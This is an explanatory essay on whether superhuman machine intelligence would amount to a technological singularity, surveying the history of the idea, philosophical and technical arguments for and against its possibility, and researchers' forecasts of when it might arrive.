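# Would superhuman machine intelligence be a singularity, and could human minds and institutions absorb it?

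## What do "superhuman machine intelligence" and "singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than any person make change too fast or too strange for people to predict or follow. The idea is about seventy years old. Mathematicians discussed it first, science-fiction writers took it up, and by 2026 the heads of large AI companies were using the word for what they think their own work is bringing about. People have meant quite different things by the word, and whether the singularity is a sensible prediction depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

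The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Nobody seriously expects a machine's intelligence to become infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, that only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity, reaches infinity on a finite date, and that exponential growth never does. In everyday use, people call both kinds of growth a "singularity" when it is too fast for them to keep up with.

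### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing, is the first person known to have used the word "singularity" about human history. In *John von Neumann* (1958), published a year after his death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase is the only record of the remark. It concerns technology in general and doesn't mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata.

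The statistician I. J. Good put a machine at the centre of the story. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
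4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since one is a definition and the other is close to obvious. The third is easier to dispute. A machine that designs machines better than any engineer can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if it can, the argument doesn't establish how long that would take, and a successor that arrives after forty years is too slow to call an explosion. People now use "intelligence explosion" for a run of self-improvement in which each generation of machines builds a more capable successor faster than the last, so the definition now includes the speed that Good left open.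 The process that might drive it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

The engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought that if somebody could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He expected the ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly through reward and punishment, which is broadly how engineers build AI systems sixty years later. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

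Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the event its present name. By his own account, he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage reprinted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". This was also a problem for science fiction writers, who could set a realistic story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between held progress back and kept the world intelligible. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge said that von Neumann had been thinking of technological progress that runs very far, whereas he himself meant specifically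 that technology creates something smarter than a human.

He set this out at length for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, taken together with their users, might do so.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
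- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

A thinking machine is only one of the routes to superhuman intelligence, though it is the one most later writers have had in mind. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware in the preceding decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He specified both dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. As of late 2026, only a few years of that range remain.

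Vinge also described a future he would not count as a singularity. Without a superhuman mind, he wrote, technology would give people only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In that future, people would be overwhelmed by technology even though nothing was smarter than they were.

The best-known dates for the singularity come from Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and inventor. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put it in 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps that date, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports, along with his prediction that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the 2029 date to 1999, when Kurzweil derived it from the computing speed he expected by 2029. Few forecasters keep a date for a quarter of a century, but doing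 so shows only consistency. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines and multiply their own intelligence a millionfold by 2045, rather than be left behind.

### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he helped to found. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He objected to the common reading of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil as predicting the same event, and complained that writers were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste".

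Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which mainly claims that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of this view, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that a careful forecaster can use to predict when AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. It is about unpredictability. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything so far. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart.

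Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and superintelligence follows quickly.

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Suppose that somebody extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict what computers will be doing in 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecast is worthless on Vinge's view and far too slow on Good's, since the machines would by then be designing the chips. A person cannot consistently hold all three strong claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence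 for another. For example, fifty years of steadily better chips are good evidence for accelerating change but very little evidence about whether a machine can design its own successor.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Taken literally, that is a claim about accelerating change. The transition would be a singularity in Vinge's sense only if a superhuman mind were driving the progress.

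### How clever is superintelligent?

The terms "superhuman machine intelligence" and "superintelligence" have mostly replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and mean the same thing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, refers to a less capable machine, one that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.

Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard for AGI. They add that existing AI models already outdo people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start rather than average at everything.

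For superintelligence the best-known definition is that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" keeps out the specialists. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman at one thing and does not qualify. The DeepMind report has the same requirement of breadth but a higher bar, because it compares the machine with large groups of human experts. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than they do, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The year is there to block a loophole. Experts with newer tools might spend the ten years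 building a superintelligence and then let it answer.)

A machine can be superintelligent by one of these two standards but not the other. It could be a much better chemist than any living chemist, a much better lawyer than any living lawyer, and so on through the professions. On a natural reading, it would then meet Bostrom's definition, but it might still be worse at developing a drug than a pharmaceutical company, which can assign thousands of people to the work and have them correct each other's mistakes. It is safest to define a superintelligence as a machine that far exceeds either the best humans or large groups of human experts in almost every intellectual task. But the difference matters when asking whether society could cope, since societies cope mostly through groups.

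A machine could meet either definition and still be comprehensible. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found, and people might likewise understand the results of a machine that outperformed every research institute. The claim that such a machine would overwhelm people goes further than either definition, and it has three versions.

### Three ways to be overwhelmed

The most radical of them is the limit of comprehension, where people could not understand the machine's ideas or reasons, however long they had. A dog can learn that the vet's table means a needle, but no number of extra years will get it to the idea of a vaccine. Vinge called a mind like a human one that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and a mind of a different kind "strong superhumanity". To make the same point, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive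 at a human insight.

Assimilation means that minds and institutions take in a change and go on making informed decisions about it. If people could not understand a machine's reasons, they would have to rely on other evidence, as patients do when they agree to an operation because of the surgeon's record. But other surgeons understand the operation and can object, whereas no person could do the same for a machine whose reasoning is beyond human comprehension. Formal proof, a mathematical argument written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, might fill part of this gap. Scalable oversight is researchers' broader term for methods that let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves.

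With the limit of pace, people could understand each change and respond to it, but not before the next one arrives. For example, if new office software takes a month to learn and management replaces it every three weeks, even capable staff never catch up. A 1989 science-fiction story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the SF Dictionary, defined the singularity this way, as a time when the effort to keep up with technology overwhelms us. Vinge's weak superhumanity also involves this limit, since people could follow a fast but human-like mind if they had enough time. Assimilation would then mean responding before the facts change again, whether the response is a court ruling or a school's rewritten course. This could happen because institutions speed up, or because the technology reaches them slowly. Economists call the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use its diffusion, and it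 often takes much longer than the invention itself.

The limit of volume is reached when people could understand any single item but there are too many to examine. This can happen even when the ideas are familiar and change is slow. A patient adult can read one website's terms of service, for example, but nobody reads the terms of every website. Scholars ran into this limit long before clever machines existed. Ulam mentions that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that it no longer seemed possible for any one brain to know more than a third of pure mathematics in more than a passing way. Good estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or about one every two and a half waking minutes for seventy years. Mathematicians coped by dividing the field among themselves, and tax offices cope by auditing a small share of returns. Assimilation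 here would mean finding the items that matter and sampling the rest well enough to know what they contain.

The remedy for one limit does not work for the others. More time would solve a problem of pace but would not help the dog understand. More readers would help with volume, but an office that cannot learn its software in three weeks gains little from hiring more people who cannot learn it in that time either. A flood of output can also happen without superintelligence, as Vinge pointed out about the glut.

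All of this assumes that someone can build such a machine, and soon enough to matter to people alive today. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle have argued that a computer cannot come to have a mind merely by running a program, and Vinge conceded that if either was right, there might never be a singularity. The economist John Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) instead questions the timing, comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

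## Why do some scientists hold that such a machine is impossible?

Some well-known arguments against thinking machines do not rule out superintelligence, even if they are correct. Searle, for example, held that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, but he allowed that it might behave exactly as though it understood. Such a machine could still do chemistry and law better than anyone alive. Superintelligence is defined by performance, so an objection rules it out only if there are tasks that a machine could not do by any method. Penrose claims that there are such tasks, based on a theorem in mathematical logic.

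### Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so exactly that a computer could check each step of a proof. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, and is strong enough for simple arithmetic, then there are true statements it cannot prove. Gödel constructed one by expressing in arithmetic the sentence "This sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved that sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would be inconsistent. So the sentence has no proof in a consistent system, and is therefore true.

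The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds:

1. Any computer is a physical version of a formal system.
2. So for any consistent computer that can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove.
3. People can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no computer is a complete model of the human mind.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. According to *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, building a machine with a person's cognitive abilities would be impossible even in principle if Lucas was right. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that the brain must use an undiscovered physical process that no computer can simulate.

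The weak point is the claim that people can see that the Gödel sentence is true, because they can see this only if they already know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians say they know this about the textbook axioms of arithmetic. But Lucas needs it for a system that reproduces everything a human mathematician can do. Such a system would be enormously long, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. A person can prove only that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared in print.

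Penrose tried to avoid the problem by starting from the person instead of the machine. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the essay site Reducing Suffering, quotes a summary of this version. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so I know that F is sound too, even with the extra assumption that I am F. I can therefore see the truth of a Gödel sentence that this enlarged system cannot prove, so I am not F. The argument depends on the premise "I know that I am sound". Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes. Perhaps they can, but nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, let alone that people know it to be.

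Critics of Lucas often cite the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". He would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it consistently. That doesn't make everyone else cleverer than Lucas. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply, compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". Even *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which derives limits on language models from similar reasoning, concedes that people are also finite and face the same limits.

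Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. His theorem does not settle which is true. Even if Lucas were right, a machine that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence could still outdo every mathematician at the problems they work on. Lean, a language for formal proofs, also has a Gödel sentence, yet in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean.

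### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, don't think that the mind is anything more than physical. They describe themselves as strict materialists. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) they nevertheless argue that AGI is impossible, because nobody can obtain the mathematics that it would need:

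1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and does not keep to a fixed set of possible states. Conversation is one of their examples, since each remark can change what both speakers are trying to achieve. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because the same equations describe it from one day to the next.

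The technical core of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) borrow an example of a non-ergodic process. Each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over a large crowd of gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a gambler who plays for a long time wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. Almost everyone is ruined, while average wealth rises because a few lucky gamblers become extremely rich.

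Machine learning depends on the assumption that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so past data are never an adequate sample of what comes next. Good results on the training data therefore do not guarantee good performance in the future.

That's right as far as it goes, but a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio has no guarantee of coping with traffic in Naples, but may still cope. Weather is a complex system too, and computers forecast it far better than an unaided person can, even though meteorologists cannot model it completely. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical object can do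 this, and nobody had to write down its equations first. They would answer that a trained neural network, unlike a brain, is itself a mathematical model. But then the question is how good the model has to be, and it could be far from complete and still beat people at most tasks.

Landgrebe and Smith's defence against the brain example is strongest when the proposal is to copy a brain. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, the programmer would need the exact physical state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that an exact copy would only reproduce one brain's history and would be no better at forecasting an open world. These objections seem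 fair, but AI companies train networks on data and do not copy brains atom by atom.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that people cite as evidence of general intelligence. They point to OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests had rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

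They do make one prediction that can be tested against results from 2026. They expect machines to fail on fresh, continually renewed problems because machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. But machines now produce correct proofs of open problems, and such a proof, at least taken as a whole, is a sequence of this kind. This is evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence against the main thesis, because mathematics has fixed rules and, unlike a negotiation, does not change while someone is working on it.

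### Is human intelligence too hard to learn?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person exists in principle. But they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), they offer a proof that the search is intractable, meaning that the time and data it needs grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

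They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to situations roughly as people do. The standard is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, the program needs only to satisfy

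Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of being right by picking a behaviour at random, n is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but not too quickly. If ten out of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, for example, then guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do slightly better than that. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries, just with some reasonable probability.

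The proof works by contradiction and uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, somebody is given a stream of examples, each a string of bits with a single bit as its label. Either a short, efficient program predicts the label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. The difficulty is similar to that of breaking a good cipher, whose output looks random to anyone without the key.

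Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Somebody could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on new examples. If the program beat chance, a predictor would exist. If it repeatedly failed to, there would almost certainly be none. This test would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but the problem has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method cannot exist. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

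Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found what looks like a serious gap in the argument. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof requires one that learns any pattern, including ciphers, provided that a computer can generate examples of it quickly. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and what people see has the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that if one replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a collection of photographs, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label them, which neural networks have done since 2012. A similar substitution would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures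 from light ones.

The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To repair it, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it in particular is intractable. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, which is a large part of why neural networks succeed with photographs.

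One could try to repair the argument by noting that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input like a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps, and that if the data leave out a secret key, the task is impossible but not very interesting. He does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and nobody else has proved it either.

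The theorem also fits existing systems poorly. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's AI fails even the low standard above, and that careful tests keep revealing how unlike people it is. But a system can prove unlike people under careful testing and still do better than chance. Language models routinely give sensible replies to questions, whereas a string of words picked at random is almost never a sensible reply.

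Even if somebody repaired the proof, it would show only that a machine cannot learn to imitate people, which superintelligence does not require. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. Van Rooij and colleagues have a good case against people who say that AGI is bound to arrive, since that claim needs an argument that the search will succeed, but they have not shown that the search will fail.

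### Bodies, goals and new ideas

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that an expert does not follow rules. A good driver sees that the car ahead is about to pull out. What matters stands out to her because she has a body, has needs, and has spent years coping with the world. A program needs rules for what matters, further rules for when to apply those, and so on without end.

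At the time, AI researchers mostly wrote explicit rules, and Dreyfus was largely right about the resulting programs. His argument is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that language models learn what is relevant indirectly, from what people have written. Dreyfus later considered neural networks and doubted that one could generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and bodies. He may well be right, but a machine that generalises in some other way could still outperform people.

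The biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli gave the argument a biological form in 2022. An organism makes and maintains itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it has its own goals. As it pursues them, it notices new uses for the things around it. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or stir soup, and nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next one from those already listed. The three argue that an algorithm can search only the possibilities its programmers have defined for it, so it can never discover a use that is really new. They conclude that no algorithm can achieve AGI.

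In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. He argues that language models have no drive to preserve themselves and that they take their goals from their users, but he also thinks that they show remarkable intelligence and that AI might eventually make better decisions than people do. It seems right that a machine can be intelligent without having goals of its own. A company looking for a new antibiotic doesn't need a machine that wants to find one. It is harder to say whether an algorithm can discover something new in the sense that Roli and his colleagues mean. A language model will suggest odd uses for a screwdriver if asked, without being given a list of uses. A critic can always say that those uses were implicit in its training data, but one can also say that most human inventions were implicit in what their inventors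 had already learned.

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on black holes, raised the problem of novelty again after OpenAI announced its mathematical results. He accepts that many of the proofs are correct, but in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) he argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of the symmetries between an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's ideas changed all of algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far done work like Abel's, on questions people had already formulated with concepts they had already developed.

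He gives two reasons to doubt that it will go further. First, language models learn from finished texts, which leave out how somebody first had the idea. Second, engineers train AI systems to reduce a measure of error called a loss function. He asks, "What is the loss function for discovering algebra", and asks the same about evolution and quantum mechanics. Nobody can write one down, because before the discovery nobody knows what to measure.

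But nobody wrote down an objective for Einstein either. Natural selection favoured those of his ancestors who survived and had children, and the brain that resulted was able to produce general relativity. So a process that optimises something simple can produce a mind that invents theories, though this doesn't show that present training methods will. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, but Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

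I think Klainerman is right about the evidence, which so far concerns proofs far more than theories.

That may not change quickly even if machines start inventing concepts, because it takes time to see how valuable a concept is. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper did not appear in print until 1846. Unlike most of the other objections, this one is about performance. Klainerman expects machines to outdo people at more and more tasks. But if machines could not come up with new theories, none would meet the definition of superintelligence, and people would still set the direction of science.

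### Is intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, and Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, both rejected the idea of "general" intelligence in essays published in 2017. Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised for some situation. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive long on the sea floor. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to rank minds on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Both concluded that it is confused to talk of a machine that is simply "smarter than humans" and then keeps getting smarter without limit.

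*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point formally. It argues that general intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, a way of weighting and scoring them, and a budget of resources, and that a claim that leaves these out has no definite meaning. It also states that this is not an argument against progress in AI.

This objection is fairly easy to answer, because the definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale. Athletic ability is not a single quantity, but one decathlete can still beat another in all ten events. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at chemistry, law and nearly everything else they do with their minds, and it would still qualify as superintelligent if squirrels were better at finding acorns. Kelly's point does make it likely that machines will be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, perhaps for a long time.

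The claim about limits is stronger. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a simple model of discovery in which an agent picks a hypothesis, tests it and moves on. A fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive. The agent picks the best one with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect agent with β = 1 always succeeds, while an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so perfect intelligence makes discovery about five times faster. The advantage never exceeds tenfold, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare productive hypotheses become.

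Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, also found in simulations that even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. The model assumes that intelligence cannot exceed 1 and that a more intelligent agent never devises a faster test. Still, a superintelligence would plausibly have to wait for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues likewise stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. These arguments concern how much such a machine could achieve, and how fast, rather than whether anyone could build one.

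### The case for possibility

The simplest argument that human-level machines are possible is that the human brain exists. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and, as far as anyone can tell, obeys ordinary physics. So matter can be arranged to do everything that people do. This doesn't show that a digital computer can do the same, that engineers could find out how, or that anything could do much better.

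The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill these gaps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His main argument is short:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
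3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Defeaters are things that would stop people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide ban.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people can learn to emulate it, the emulation will be an AI. Lucas and Penrose deny that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain the model needed to emulate it. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight, so people, who have some of both, ought to be able to produce it too. One reply is that evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. Another is that intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their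 own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere, so our existence is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, which answers Bowden's joke better than Good's estimate of the cost does. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can give a network more data, more computing power or a better design. There is also no obvious reason why human intelligence should be the maximum. The size of the birth canal and the food our ancestors could catch limited the human brain, and these limits don't apply to a data centre.

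The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument and is the least secure of the three, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. None of the objections above shows that any of the steps is impossible, but Chalmers's argument is not a proof either. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still not expect to see a superintelligence in their lifetime.

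## Why do others think it is far off, and how have such forecasts fared?

Many AI researchers accept that superintelligence is possible but think it is far off. They largely agree on what existing systems do badly, but not on whether fixing it will take a new kind of machine or many more years of work on the present kind. Some of them have predicted dates that no longer seem very distant.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

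Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong route. They learn to predict the next word of a text, whereas he argues that an intelligent system needs a model of the world, so that it can work out what its actions would do before it acts. In 2023 he expressed one of his objections as a formula. Suppose that every word a model produces has a chance e of sending the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Then an answer of n words stays on course with probability

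(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error in each word, is 1%, a hundred-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a thousand-word answer has almost none. This would be a serious problem for a system that couldn't correct its errors, but the formula doesn't apply to a model that runs its own code and fixes it when it crashes.

LeCun has also argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through her eyes than any language model from text. That may be true, but children born blind also grow up intelligent. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, so he evidently still favors that approach. Yet in 2024 he said it might take only about a decade.

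Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects mainly that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they cope with cases resembling their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that engineers will need to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. He dismissed a prominent forecast of superintelligence in 2027 as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Schmidt's forecast has turned out much better than Marcus's reply. Marcus has also bet money on his general view, wagering that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks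 by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thinks the present approach can get there, but slowly, because models do not keep learning from their work as an employee does, and making them reliable takes a lot of effort. At Tesla he found that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and so on, took about the same effort. In January 2026 he wrote that, within a couple of months, he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having AI agents write about 80% of it. That rapid change in coding is still compatible with a decade of work on the remaining nines.

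Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives no date and distrusts the people who do. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that researchers mistake success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to have made progress towards landing on the moon. This is a fair warning against extrapolating progress without knowing where it leads, but it was more persuasive when each program could do only one thing. The same language model now writes code, proves theorems and drafts contracts, so the progress is harder to call narrow.

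The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. Brooks thinks that when people see a machine do something well, they assume it has the general competence of a person who can do the same thing. He also thinks they underestimate how long it takes to get a working prototype into everyday use. He may well be right about robots, but a machine could be superintelligent without being good at physical tasks.

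LeCun's decade would end in about 2034 and Karpathy's in about 2035. Larger groups of researchers have given later dates than either sceptic.

### What researchers say when asked for a date

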